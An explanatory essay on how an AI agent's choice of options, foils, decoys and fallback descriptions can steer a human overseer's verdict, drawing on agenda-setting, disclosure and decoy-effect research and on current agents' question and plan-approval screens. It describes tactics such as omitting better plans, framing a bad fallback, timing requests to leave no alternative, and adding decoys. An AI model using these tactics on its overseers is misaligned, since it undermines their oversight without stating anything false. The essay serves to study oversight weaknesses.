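# How an AI's choice of comparison alternatives can steer a human overseer's verdict

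## The agent, the overseer and the options shown for comparison

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that works through a task in many steps and chooses most of those steps itself. It may edit files, run commands, write code or spend money. Because agents make mistakes, some of them serious, their makers usually leave certain decisions to a person, called the overseer, who approves the agent's proposal, rejects it, rates it or picks among alternatives. The overseer has rarely done the work and seldom has time to redo it, and so judges the proposal largely by what the agent reports.

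An agent's report to its overseer describes the agent's choice and often also determines which alternatives the overseer compares it with. A plan that takes four days looks quick beside one that takes nine and slow beside one that takes two. Whoever picks the alternatives therefore has some influence over the verdict, and at present the agent often picks them.

The *feasible set* is every option that someone could carry out, including options the overseer is never shown and options the agent never thought of. The *comparison set* is the options the overseer sees, including the agent's choice. A *foil* is an option that the report shows or names as the alternative against which to judge the agent's choice. The *fallback* is what happens if the overseer says no, or what the agent says will happen, and the two may differ. *Option-set dependence* is a change in the verdict on one option when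 only the other options shown change.

### Five ways to move a database

Suppose a company has a database on a failing server and asks an agent to move it. The overseer cares about two things, the days of work and the percentage risk of losing data, and would accept a day and a half of extra work to remove one percentage point of risk. A plan's score is therefore the days of work plus 1.5 times the percentage risk, and lower is better.

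| Plan | Days of work | Risk of data loss (%) | Cost | Compared with P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (the agent's choice) | 4 | 6 | 13 | |
| Q | 9 | 2 | 12 | 1 lower |
| R | 5 | 7 | 15.5 | 2.5 higher |
| S | 4 | 3 | 8.5 | 4.5 lower |
| Do nothing | 0 | 30 | 45 | 32 higher |

P beats R because it is both faster and safer. It loses narrowly to Q, but that result depends on how many days the overseer treats as equal to one percentage point of risk. At 1.25 days per point the two plans tie at 11.5, and below that rate P wins. Few people know their own rate to within a quarter of a day, so a real overseer could easily choose either plan.

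S takes the same four days as P and carries half the risk, so it is better than P at any exchange rate between time and risk. An overseer who approves P when S was available loses the equivalent of four and a half days of work.

The formula is used to tell when an overseer's verdict is wrong and by how much, though real overseers do not use a formula to reach their verdicts.

### What the agent controls in each kind of verdict

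An overseer who can only approve or reject a proposal has to compare it with the fallback, which is whatever happens after a "no". The agent writes the proposal and often describes the fallback too. If a "no" means leaving the database where it is, the total is 13 days with P and 45 without it, so the overseer should approve P. If a "no" sends the agent back to look further, and it would then find S, the overseer should reject P, provided the extra search takes less than 4.5 days. The right verdict on P therefore depends on the fallback, which the agent may describe in only a sentence or two.

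When an overseer rates a plan, say from one to ten, the agent does not normally set the scale, but it can supply the reference points that give the numbers their meaning. "P cuts the risk of data loss by four fifths" and "P carries twice the risk of the safest four-day plan" are both true, the first compared with doing nothing and the second compared with S. An overseer who reads the second statement will probably give P a lower mark than one who reads the first.

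The agent has the most room to influence the verdict when the overseer picks from a list. It decides which options to include, how many there are, their order and wording, and which one is labelled "recommended". P ranks first on a list of P, R and doing nothing, but a close second if Q is added and well behind if S is added.

The remaining kind of verdict is a preference between two options, a format that developers also use to train language models. If the agent supplies both options, it can pair P with R, and P will win every time. If someone else picks the rival, P will beat two of its four possible rivals and lose to the other two.

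### What current agents put in front of people

This is easiest to see in coding agents, because their makers document the screens in detail. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, states in its guide for developers that "Claude generates the questions and options." Each use of the question tool presents one to four questions, with two to four options for each. A developer who builds an application on the agent displays the questions and passes back the answers, but cannot add questions to that flow. Anthropic acknowledges in the guide that the options will not always cover what a user wants, and suggests an "Other" choice where the user can type.

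Gemini CLI, an agent that runs in a command line, works in nearly the same way. Google's *Ask User Tool* gives an example in which the agent asks the user to choose between two databases. It describes PostgreSQL as a "Powerful, open source object-relational database system" and SQLite as a "C-library that implements a SQL database engine". Both descriptions are accurate, but only the first includes praise, and the agent lists no other databases. This is only a sample in a manual and isn't steering anyone, but it suggests that small choices about which options to list and how to describe them could steer a user.

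Some agents also mark the option they recommend. The guidance in OpenClaw's *Ask user*, written for an agent that people can reach through Slack, Telegram and other chat services, is to put the recommended option first and add "(Recommended)" to its label. In early 2026, the instructions for OpenAI's coding agent Codex in *plan prompt (#9975)*, from a public copy of the Codex code, similarly called for two to four mutually exclusive options and a recommended default. OpenAI may have revised these instructions since.

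An agent can also proceed without an answer. If nobody replies to an OpenClaw question within the time limit, fifteen minutes by default, the agent continues on its best judgment. Under the Codex instructions, the agent went ahead with the recommended option and recorded this as an assumption. According to Anthropic's description of Claude Code's tools, Claude waits indefinitely by default, but a user can set a limit of one to ten minutes, after which it proceeds on its own judgment. When an agent proceeds this way, the fallback is whatever it prefers rather than doing nothing.

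These designs include safeguards. OpenClaw reserves its questions for decisions that belong to the user, bars the agent from using them to get its own plan confirmed, and adds a free-text answer to every ordinary question. But overseers can use the free-text answer to suggest S only if they already know about it.

For larger tasks, the agent writes a full plan and waits for approval. GitHub (2026) added this mode to the command-line version of its Copilot agent, calling it one of the features users requested most, and OpenAI's *Best practices* recommends planning first for complex or ambiguous tasks. When a Claude Code plan is ready, the menu in Anthropic's documentation offers two ways to approve it, which differ in how closely the user will check the edits that follow, and one way to reject it, "keep planning". Users can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it. The approval screen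 in xAI's *Plan Mode* lets the user approve the plan, request changes, comment on particular lines or quit. Neither screen has a place for an alternative plan, though users can ask for one if they think of it.

Many smaller decisions no longer reach a person. Recent versions of Claude Code start by default in auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that exceed the user's request, target unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to result from hostile text the agent has read. The mode also nudges the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions. This check guards against dangerous actions, so there would be no reason for it to block P, which is within the request, even if a better plan exists.

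Reports on finished work involve comparisons too. Anthropic advises users to have Claude show evidence of success, such as the output of a test, rather than just claim it, because reading evidence is faster than repeating the check. This is good advice, but a passed test shows only that the chosen approach worked, not whether another would have worked better. The problem is more serious in research reports, where an agent testing a new method needs a baseline, an older method to compare it with. Unless someone has fixed the baseline in advance, the agent picks it, and a method that beats a poorly tuned baseline by ten percent may well lose to a carefully tuned one.

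Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, see a general pattern in how companies design agents: "Systems are built to surface their own processing on their own terms." This is a position paper, so the claim interprets earlier research rather than reporting a new measurement, though the screens above fit it well enough. The paper also describes habits and incentives that would make a slanted comparison set harder to notice. People who approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention, which the paper calls approval fatigue. Experienced developers take an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. And the overseer is usually also the user, who wants the job finished. Experiments can test how often such overseers look beyond what the agent shows them, and a later section covers one such trial, of analysts working with Claude Code.

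One remedy Mitchell and colleagues list is to offer the user several options before a consequential step, instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject. That may well make people think harder. It also means the user picks from a list rather than approving or rejecting one proposal, and if the agent writes the list, it now controls the alternatives as well as the proposal.

### How the choice of comparisons moves the verdict

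The simplest way for the agent to steer the verdict is to leave options out. Suppose it shows P, R and doing nothing, but omits S. An overseer who applies the cost formula correctly will pick P, and will be right about the three options shown. Careful judgment doesn't prevent the error, because the overseer can't examine the missing option. The overseer's preferences also satisfy a condition that choice theorists call independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which a preference between two options does not depend on which other options are present. The overseer prefers P to R and S to P, whatever else is on the list. The verdict on P still changes when S is added, so even an overseer with consistent preferences can reach a verdict that depends on which options are shown.

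The agent can change how the overseer values the options shown only if the overseer is less orderly than one who follows the formula. When P and Q are the only options, Q wins by one point of cost. Adding R changes neither plan, so the formula still favours Q. But an overseer comparing by eye may notice that P beats R on both safety and speed, while Q is safer than R but slower, and may start to prefer P. R would then be a decoy, an option that serves to make another look good. The agent has hidden nothing, and the overseer has more information than before but is less likely to choose Q. The overseer's preference between P and Q now depends on R, which the independence condition rules out.

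The agent can also steer the overseer by choosing which alternatives its explanation discusses, even when the report lists every option. A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this rather than that?" by citing differences between the two. Suppose a table at the back of the report shows all five plans, and the text explains why the agent chose P. P is a day faster than R and slightly safer. It is five days faster than Q but adds four percentage points of risk. It has no advantage over S on either measure. If the text compares P only with R, the explanation is sound, but the overseer may never ask why the agent chose P over S. Asking that would have led them to reject P.

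In these examples, an agent can steer the overseer's verdict without saying anything false, so a rule that forbids false statements would not catch it.

Steering the verdict doesn't require an intention to mislead either. The agent may have stopped searching once it had P and never found S. The question tool may allow only four options when there are five plans, so the agent has to leave one out. Training may have favoured reports with weak alternatives because people approved those reports more often. Every comparison also leaves out most of the feasible options, as it should, because an overseer couldn't realistically review every possible way of moving a database.

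A missing option therefore doesn't prove that the list is faulty. Leaving out R does the overseer no harm, but if S is left out, the overseer loses four and a half days. One can test how the verdict changes when P stays the same and the other options change, without any theory of the agent's motives. If overseers abandon P once S is added, they are judging well and the earlier list was at fault. If they switch from Q to P once R is added, the new list has changed their judgment even though they have no new reason to prefer P.

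## Leaving good options off the list

In the database example, an overseer who judges every listed plan correctly will still approve P if the agent leaves out Q and S, although P is only the third best of the five plans. Sixteen possible lists include P, from P alone to all five plans, and P is the best plan on the four that contain neither Q nor S. The agent could get any plan approved this way by leaving out every better one. To get R approved, for example, it would leave out P as well as Q and S.

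The overseer can still refuse. Even an agent that writes the whole list has to offer something the overseer likes at least as much as the fallback, so the fallback limits how bad the winning plan can be.

### The agenda-setter model

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out how much someone proposing public spending can gain within that limit. A school superintendent, for example, proposes a budget and the residents vote yes or no. Nobody else can put a budget on the ballot. If the residents vote no, spending goes to a fallback level that the law usually fixes in advance, such as zero or last year's figure. The superintendent, whom Romer and Rosenthal call the agenda setter, knows what the voters want and prefers the largest budget that will pass.

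A single voter can stand in for the overseer. Suppose this voter's ideal budget is 50 and they dislike overshooting it as much as falling short. The voter will accept any proposal that is at least as close to 50 as the fallback is. A fallback of 20 is 30 away from the ideal, so the voter accepts anything from 20 to 80, and the setter proposes 80. A fallback of 40 is only 10 away, so the most the setter can get is 60. As long as the fallback is below the ideal, the highest acceptable proposal is twice the ideal, minus the fallback.

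| Fallback | Highest budget the voter accepts | Distance of that budget from the voter's ideal of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 20 | 80 | 30 |
| 40 | 60 | 10 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 70 | 70 (the fallback itself) | 20 |

The voter gains nothing from any of these votes, since a budget of 80 is as far from 50 as a budget of 20. The setter gets all the benefit of moving away from the fallback. Accepting 80 still isn't a mistake, because refusing it would bring 20, which is no better. A proposal of 50 would beat both, but voters can't hold out for it because only the setter can make proposals. Romer and Rosenthal therefore compare the setter to a monopolist.

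The assumption that voters dislike overspending and underspending equally only simplifies the arithmetic. Romer and Rosenthal assume that each voter has a most-preferred level of spending and likes budgets less the further they are from it in either direction. The setter needs half the votes. When the fallback is below the median voter's ideal, lowering it never reduces the largest budget the setter can pass and often raises it. Once the fallback reaches the median ideal, the setter can't pass anything larger.

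Their example is a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on the new one. Standard cost-benefit analysis suggests that if a new bridge is worth building, its best size shouldn't depend on the old one's condition. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can pass a budget that every voter would prefer to cut.

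Romer and Rosenthal also proposed testing their model in Oregon, where school boards needed voters' approval for any budget above a legal amount that depended on what the district had spent in 1916. Present-day boards couldn't change the 1916 figures, which varied widely and left many districts with a fallback budget of zero. Under the model, districts with a low 1916 figure should now spend more, other things equal, but the 1978 paper doesn't report the result of the test. A sequel, *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979), extended the model to uncertain turnout and to a series of votes.

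Research on committees from the same period supports the general idea. According to *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), controlling only a group's agenda appears to be enough to control its decision in a range of circumstances, although nobody yet knew how wide that range was.

### A bad fallback gives the agent more room

Oregon's voters could look up their fallback in the law. An overseer often learns the fallback from the agent, so the agent can also influence the outcome by misstating it, which Romer and Rosenthal's setter could not do. Suppose the overseer's ideal is 50 and the real fallback is 40, but the agent presents it as 20. The overseer will accept 80 and end up 30 away from the ideal, when refusing would have left them 10 away.

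A rule against false statements forbids an agent from inventing a bad fallback, but the agent can often get the same effect with a true statement. For example, it might say, "If we leave the database where it is, there is a 30 percent risk of losing data." Leaving the database there is one possible result of a "no", but if the agent would actually respond by searching for another plan, it has described the wrong fallback. The agent can also make the real fallback worse, for instance by asking for approval an hour before the old server shuts down, when there is no time left to find another plan.

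In the database example, the fallback determines how slow a plan the overseer should tolerate. If the fallback is doing nothing, the overseer should approve a plan as risky as P even if it takes 36 days of work. If the fallback is one more day of searching that turns up S, the overseer should refuse any equally risky plan that takes more than half a day.

This complicates a common safety rule, under which an agent may do nothing until a person approves. Romer and Rosenthal found that voters can be better off when the setter may impose some tax without their approval. If every tax needs a vote, a "no" means no service at all, and the setter can use that threat to pass a very large budget. Romer and Rosenthal made the same objection to zero-base budgeting, a reform then before the US Congress that would have made agencies justify their programs from scratch every five years. They expected it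 to strengthen the agencies it was meant to restrain, where a majority did not want to lose the service. An approval rule does stop an agent from acting alone, which may be the most important consideration when an action is dangerous. But when a task has to be done, an overseer with a tolerable plan in reserve is in a much stronger position than one whose only alternative is nothing.

### Whether a suspicious overseer can undo the omission

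The voters in this model know what is on offer and what will happen if they refuse. An overseer who isn't shown S doesn't know that it exists, but could reason that an agent with nothing to hide would have shown more. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that this kind of suspicion can force full disclosure.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) gives a version in which a salesperson has several pieces of data about a product. The salesperson can hold back any of them but can't misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can check or because the law punishes false advertising. The same reasoning applies to an agent that has compared P with the best alternative it found. Suppose P takes 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 days longer than that alternative, and the overseer considers all five equally likely. The agent can show the comparison or leave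 it out, and it wants the overseer to believe the difference is small.

If agents never showed the comparison, the overseer would guess the average gap, which is 2. An agent with a gap of 0 or 1 would then do better by showing it. Once those agents do, silence means a gap of 2, 3 or 4, and the overseer's guess rises to 3. An agent with a gap of 2 then does better by showing the comparison too, so silence means a gap of 3 or 4 and the guess rises to 3.5. That gives an agent with a gap of 3 a reason to show it as well. Only the agent with a gap of 4 stays silent, and the overseer correctly infers its gap.

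Milgrom's proof is shorter than the step-by-step version. An agent can always show everything, so it will never accept an estimate worse than the truth. But a rational overseer's estimates must be right on average, so if none are too harsh, none can be too generous either, and the overseer learns the truth in every case.

Milgrom sets out the strong assumptions this conclusion needs. Communication must be free, and the buyer must be able to verify both the data and a statement such as "I have reported everything I know." Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to take in only a few pieces of data. The salesperson then shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. The buyer isn't fooled about the product on average, but never learns what the other data were.

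An overseer reading a short list is in a similar position to Milgrom's buyer, but needs more than an estimate of quality. In the database move, an overseer who correctly infers that a better plan exists can refuse P, but can't approve S if nobody has described it. Suspicion therefore helps only if refusing leads to a better list, for instance because the overseer can ask for more options (discussed in a later section).

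### When silence has an innocent explanation

The argument also assumes that the overseer knows the agent has something to show. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would affect the share price but not the firm's future earnings. According to the disclosure argument, investors should assume the worst about a silent manager, which would push the manager to release the forecast. One answer is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding a bad forecast or has none.

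The database example shows how much this helps an agent with something to hide. Suppose there are ten agents, and five have no comparison to show because they never looked for an alternative. Their plans take 2 days longer than the best alternative on average, but neither they nor the overseer knows the gap for any particular plan. The other five looked and found gaps of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 days. If the agents with gaps of 3 and 4 say nothing, the overseer faces seven silent agents whose gaps total 17 days, so the best guess for any one of them is about 2.4 days. The agents with gaps of 0, 1 and 2 will show their comparisons because their gaps are smaller than that guess, while the agents with gaps of 3 and 4 will stay silent because theirs are larger. No agent has a reason to change, so the process that forced every agent to disclose stops partway. Even with perfect reasoning, the overseer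 underestimates the worst agent's gap by more than a day and a half.

Silence gives less cover when more agents have made a comparison. If nine out of ten had made one, only those of them with a gap of 4 days would stay silent, and the overseer would estimate a silent agent's gap at about 3.3 days. A record of which alternatives the agent examined therefore helps the overseer. But it also gives an agent that wants P approved a reason to stop searching as soon as it finds P, because the agent then truly has nothing to disclose. The overseer would need to know how hard the agent looked as well as what it found.

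Studying an agent's past recommendations may not be enough to settle the question, as Kops and Tsakas (2026) show in *Choice via AI*. In their model, an AI system first interprets the list of options, possibly wrongly, and then recommends its favourite from the list as it understood it. It may overlook an option without meaning to. For example, an agent told to "keep the current provider" might wrongly conclude that S was ruled out. Kops and Tsakas prove that the same record of recommendations can fit several different sets of preferences, so every recommendation may match what the user wants while the system's preferences do not.

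Their model does allow one useful inference, assuming that adding options to a list never makes the agent overlook one it had noticed before. Suppose the agent recommends Q from a short list and S from a longer list that includes the short one. It must still have considered Q the second time, so it prefers S to Q. If it recommends Q from both lists, it may prefer Q to S or may never have considered S, and the overseer can't tell which.

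### How sceptical people are in practice

Even where the disclosure argument should work, it depends on people treating silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple laboratory game. A sender chose whether to disclose private information to a receiver, who then acted on the disclosure or the silence. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback.

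The feedback matters here because overseers seldom get any. A receiver who learns after each round what the silent senders were hiding can become more suspicious. An overseer who approves P sees the database arrive safely on its new server but gets no sign that S would have been safer, and this could happen over thousands of approvals.

People who are shown part of the information may not become more suspicious of what is missing. In the experiment reported in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders could disclose either one or two attributes. With two, they revealed more unfavourable information because they expected receivers to become suspicious of anything missing, especially if they disclosed only one. The receivers did not become more suspicious. An agent that reports how many days of work a plan needs but not its risk might therefore meet less resistance than it expects.

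In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026), senders chose which items to disclose from a pool of evidence that the receiver could verify, which is closer to an agent choosing which alternatives to show. The experiment separated the effect of selecting favourable items from the effect of withholding items. It confirmed the theory's main predictions and suggested that selection had the bigger influence. If the same holds for agents, counting the options on a list is a poor check for slant, since a full list can be as slanted as a short one.

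None of these experiments involved an AI agent, and the receivers judged hidden information rather than choosing among plans. Overseers may do worse than these receivers, who at least knew their opponent had something to gain. Survey respondents, who have no opponent, also tend to choose from the answers offered, as a later section describes.

### Recommending the plan that is easier to approve

In the cases so far, the agent has wanted a plan that a fully informed overseer would reject. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) shows that recommendations can go wrong even when the adviser and the decision-maker agree on which project is best. In the paper's model, they disagree only about the fallback of rejecting every project, which leaves the adviser with nothing and the decision-maker with something. A consultant who wants to be hired, a department that wants to fill a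 post, and an agent that is supposed to finish a task are all in roughly this position.

Their example has two projects. Project one is worth either 1 or 7, and project two is worth either 4 or 6, with equal chances in each case. The adviser knows the actual values, and the decision-maker knows only the odds. If the adviser always recommends the better project, a recommendation of project one means it is worth 7, since it is better only then. A recommendation of project two means that project one is worth 1 and project two is worth 4 or 6, which averages 5. Project two has the higher average value, at 5 against 4, but project one looks better when the adviser recommends it.

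If the fallback is worth less than 5, the decision-maker accepts either recommendation, so the adviser has no reason to mislead. If the fallback is worth 5.25, the decision-maker would still accept project one but would refuse project two, which is worth only 5 on average when an honest adviser recommends it. The adviser then has a reason to recommend project one even when it is worth 1 and project two is worth 4, because the adviser prefers a poor project to none.

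In equilibrium, when project one is worth 1 and project two is worth 4, the adviser recommends project one 40 percent of the time, even though it is inferior. Because the adviser now recommends project two less often when it is worth only 4, that recommendation is more credible, and the average value of a recommended project two rises to 5.25, the value of the fallback. The decision-maker always accepts project one and accepts project two a quarter of the time. Recommending project two when it is worth 4 therefore gives the adviser an average of 1, the same as project one would bring for certain, so the adviser is willing to recommend either.

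Che and colleagues call this pandering. Both sides would be better off if the decision-maker could trust the adviser and accept the better project every time. The decision-maker knows about the distortion but can't remove it by being careful. With a fallback worth 5, the decision-maker expects a value of 6. As the fallback improves to 5.25 and then 5.5, the expected value falls to 5.7 and then 5.5. Above 5.5, the decision-maker refuses every project.

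The agenda-setter model, in which a better fallback protects the person deciding, assumes a different conflict from Che and colleagues' model. Romer and Rosenthal's setter wants a bigger budget than the voters do, and a better fallback limits how much bigger it can be. Che and colleagues' adviser wants the same project as the decision-maker but fears that the decision-maker will choose no project at all, and a moderately better fallback makes that fear worse. It would help to know which conflict is present before improving an overseer's fallback. An agent resembles the setter if it prefers P because P is less work for it, and the adviser if it only wants its work approved.

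Pandering could easily occur in software work. Suppose an agent has good reason to think that an obscure migration tool would be safest for the database, but the reason comes from scattered details that the overseer has no time to check. A famous tool would do the job less well, but the agent wouldn't have to justify it, so the agent recommends that one. It may also leave the obscure tool off the list, since listing it would only invite questions. The incentive to omit it is the same, although this step goes beyond Che and colleagues' result because they model a recommendation rather than a list.

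They also consider remedies. In the example, letting the adviser choose the project gives the decision-maker an expected value of 6, which is better than taking advice when the fallback is worth between 5 and 6. Delegation works because the two sides agree about the projects, and it would be a bad idea with an agent that simply wanted P. The decision-maker can do slightly better by committing in advance to accept project one always and project two a quarter of the time, because the adviser then has no need to distort the recommendation. In their more general model, though, some pandering remains even under the best such commitment. They also find that a project that is hard to sell becomes more credible when its rivals are strong. An honest agent with an unfamiliar plan can therefore gain from showing good alternatives.

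### When a shorter list helps

Overseers do need someone to shorten the list of options. Romer and Rosenthal worried about controlled agendas, but granted that such agendas make a decision easier to reach and always produce one, whereas open competition between proposals may produce none. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) shows by experiment that people can make better choices from a list that an AI system has shortened.

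The researchers recruited 1,600 people to play a game about fighting a forest fire. The forest was a ten-by-ten grid of tiles, and at each step the player chose one burning tile to put out while the fire spread at random to neighbouring tiles. The score was the number of healthy tiles left at the end. Each person played ten games, and the researchers doubled the pay of the top tenth of players to encourage effort.

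An AI system trained to play through reinforcement learning scored every burning tile at each step. The researchers rescaled these scores so that the best tile had 1 and the worst had 0, and let the player choose only among tiles whose score was within a certain tolerance of the best. A tolerance of 0 left the player with essentially one tile, while a tolerance of 1 allowed every burning tile. They also added a small random boost to every score except the best, which made the effect of changing the tolerance smooth enough for an algorithm to find the best setting efficiently.

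Players did best with a tolerance of around 0.1. Their average reward, which penalised each tile that caught fire, was 29.65 percent higher than that of people who chose among all the burning tiles, and 2.31 percent higher than that of the AI system playing alone. Most of the improvement therefore came from the AI system, which was already much better at the game than unaided players, but the players' choices improved the result slightly.

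The same rule would serve the overseer of the database move well if the agent scored plans by the overseer's formula. On a scale from 0 to 1, S would score 1, Q about 0.90, P about 0.88, R about 0.81 and doing nothing 0. A tolerance of 0.1 would nearly always keep S and Q on the list and drop P. But if the agent scored P and R highest, the rule would list only those two, and the overseer would choose P. Whether narrowing helps depends on whether the AI system's valuations serve the human's goal. They did in the fire game, because the researchers trained the system on the same rewards they used to judge the players.

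The experiment had two further protections that an agent's report usually lacks. Players could still see the excluded tiles, which the game showed in faded colours, whereas an overseer doesn't see the plans an agent has left out. The researchers also chose the tolerance by measuring how well people did at each setting. If the system's valuations had been poor, those measurements would have led them to allow a wider choice, up to the full set of tiles.

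Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one toy game and that real decisions may differ. The effect would also be much harder to measure outside a game, because they could run 400 games at each setting and compare the results, while a company moves its database only once. If the overseer approves P, nobody carries out S, so there is no score for S that would reveal the list was too short.

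## Adding a weak option: decoy and compromise effects

Adding a useless option such as R to a list of P and Q can sway only overseers who are unsure how many days of work a percentage point of risk is worth, but most overseers are probably unsure. Psychologists and marketing researchers have studied the effect since the early 1980s, mostly with products such as beer, cars and televisions. They still disagree about how often it occurs outside the laboratory.

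### Luce's rule and regularity

People who face the same choice twice don't always choose the same way, so theories of choice usually predict probabilities. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that each option x has a positive value v(x), and that the probability of choosing it is its value divided by the summed value of the set:

probability of choosing x = v(x) / (sum of v(y) over every option y in the set)

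Suppose P has a value of 4 and Q a value of 5. (Higher values are better here, unlike the costs in the database table.) With only those two on the list, overseers choose P four times in nine (44 percent) and Q 56 percent of the time. Adding R, with a value of 1, lowers P to 40 percent and Q to 50 percent, and overseers choose R the other 10 percent of the time.

Dividing P's share by Q's share cancels the sum and leaves v(P)/v(Q), so the odds of P against Q are 4 to 5 whatever else is on the list. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

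Luce's rule also implies regularity, the condition that adding an option never raises another option's share. The new option increases the sum but leaves v(P) unchanged, so P's share can only fall. Regularity is much weaker than Luce's rule and can hold where the rule fails. Suppose the agent adds a near copy of P, the same plan with a different contractor. The copy will take most of its share from P, because an overseer who wanted Q, the safer plan, still wants it. Researchers call this the similarity effect. Under Luce's rule, the copy would also have a value of 4, and Q's share would drop from 56 to 38 percent. The similarity effect changes the odds between P and Q, which breaks independence, but neither plan gains share, so regularity holds.

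R resembles P far more than it resembles Q. By the similarity effect, adding R should lower P's chance of being chosen more than Q's, and by regularity it can't raise P's chance.

### The first decoy experiment

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) found in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* that both predictions can fail. Their experiment used options related in the same way as P, Q and the decoy R, which is worse than P on both measures but faster than Q. They call P's counterpart the target and Q's the competitor.

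They asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, photographic film and television sets, each described by two numbers. One beer cost $1.80 a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100, while the other cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. The decoy was meant to favor different products for different groups, so each product was the target for some students and the competitor for others.

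People chose a decoy only about 2 percent of the time, but adding one raised the target's share in 18 of 24 comparisons, and the average gain was 9.2 percentage points. One car's share rose from 44 to 66 percent. The table shows how the gain depended on the decoy's position, and it pairs each beer with an equivalent for the database move.

| Position of the decoy | Beer example | Database equivalent | Average gain for the target (points) |
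|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the target on its strong side, worse on its weak side | $1.80, quality 40 or 30 | 4 days, 7% or 8% risk | 13 |
| Worse than the target on both | $2.20, quality 40 | 5 days, 7% risk (plan R) | 8 |
| Worse on the target's strong side, equal on its weak side | $2.20, quality 50 | 6 days, 6% risk | 4 |

R is the middle kind. If 46 percent of overseers would choose P over Q, a gain of 8 points would give P a majority of 54 percent. An agent could create a stronger decoy by offering a plan that takes four days, like P, but carries more risk.

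Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again with the decoys removed. The target's share fell only 3 points, from 56 percent to 53. Huber and colleagues think the drop was small because students repeated their earlier choices. If so, taking a decoy off the list later doesn't fully undo its effect.

Many researchers call this the attraction effect, but Castillo points out that the name covers two effects. In the first, people choose P more often when the decoy R is on the list than when Q is the only alternative, which violates regularity. In the second, people choose P more often when the decoy favours P than when it favours Q, which need not violate regularity. An agent that picks the decoy could use either effect.

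### Moving a plan to the middle

An extra option can also help P without being worse than it. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, found that options tend to gain share when they become the middle of the set, which he called the compromise effect. In the main experiment, with 372 students at three universities, a $299 television rose from 23 to 48 percent of choices when it became the middle option. The eleven options tested, across five product categories, had shares 17.5 percentage points higher on average when they were in the middle, and nine of the eleven differences were statistically significant.

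The database table already contains an option that could do this for P, which is doing nothing. It takes no work and carries a 30 percent risk, so listing it alongside P and Q makes P the moderate choice. If the agent instead adds a plan that takes 20 days and cuts the risk to 1 percent, Q becomes the moderate choice. Both lists are honest, and in both the added option is worse for the overseer than P or Q.

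The extreme option doesn't have to be available. Simonson described an extreme option for apartments and calculator batteries but told students they couldn't choose it. Students still chose the option next to it more often. One battery's share rose from 40 to 66 percent and another's from 34 to 60. An agent might therefore make P look moderate by truthfully writing that it had also considered a one-day plan, but that this wasn't possible this week.

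### Having to justify the choice

Simonson thinks both effects arise because people who can't decide look for a reason to choose one option. Whether P is better than Q depends on how much safety is worth, and reasonable people differ about that. But P is better than R on both counts whatever anyone's tastes, so someone torn between P and Q can use that as a reason to choose P. People can justify a middle option differently, by saying that it combines some of each advantage.

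To test this, Simonson promised some students that their choices would stay confidential. Others had to print their names and were told that the class would evaluate their choices and might ask for a justification. Across both groups, 31 percent chose the $1.90 beer when the only alternative was its competitor. The share was 43 percent with a decoy favoring it and 19 percent with a decoy favoring the competitor. Across the four beers and cars in the test, changing which option the decoy favored shifted choices by an average of 17 points more among students who expected to justify themselves. The compromise effect hardly changed, although it had been stronger under the same pressure in a pilot study with 147 students.

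Companies often make a named person answerable for an approval in the hope that they will take more care, but this may also strengthen the decoy's effect. An overseer who must defend the decision to a manager, and doesn't know how the manager weighs time against risk, has more reason to rely on the fact that P beats R. Slower thinking may not help much either. Simonson found that people who chose the dominating or middle option tended to have gone through a more elaborate and difficult decision process.

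### Other explanations

The need to justify a choice can't fully explain the decoy effect, because the effect also appears in other species, which don't have to justify their choices to anyone. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, cite studies that found it in monkeys, hummingbirds, honeybees and slime moulds.

One simpler explanation is that people count wins. P beats Q on speed and R on both measures, for three wins. Q beats each of the others on safety, for two. Without R, P and Q have one win each. Another explanation, based on attention, comes from a leading mathematical model that Hasan and colleagues describe, in which people give more weight to comparisons between similar options. P and R are similar, so their comparison gets a lot of weight, and P always wins it.

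Huber and colleagues also considered whether the decoy changes how big a difference looks. With only P and Q on the list, the risk runs from 2 to 6 percent, and Q's advantage covers the whole range. Adding R raises the top of the range to 7 percent, so the same advantage covers four fifths of it. P's five-day advantage still covers the entire range of work. If people judge a difference by how much of the range it covers, adding R makes Q's extra safety look smaller.

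The evidence for this was mixed. Decoys that widened the range on the target's weaker attribute worked best, but widening it further made no difference. Economists have since built models on opposite assumptions. *A Model of Relative Thinking* (Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2021) assumes that a wider range makes a given difference seem smaller. *A Model of Focusing in Economic Choice* (Kőszegi and Szeidl, 2013) assumes that people pay more attention to whatever varies most, in which case adding R would make the overseer think harder about risk and would help Q. The decoy experiments fit the first assumption better, though an agent that added very dangerous plans to its list might still only make the overseer more worried about risk.

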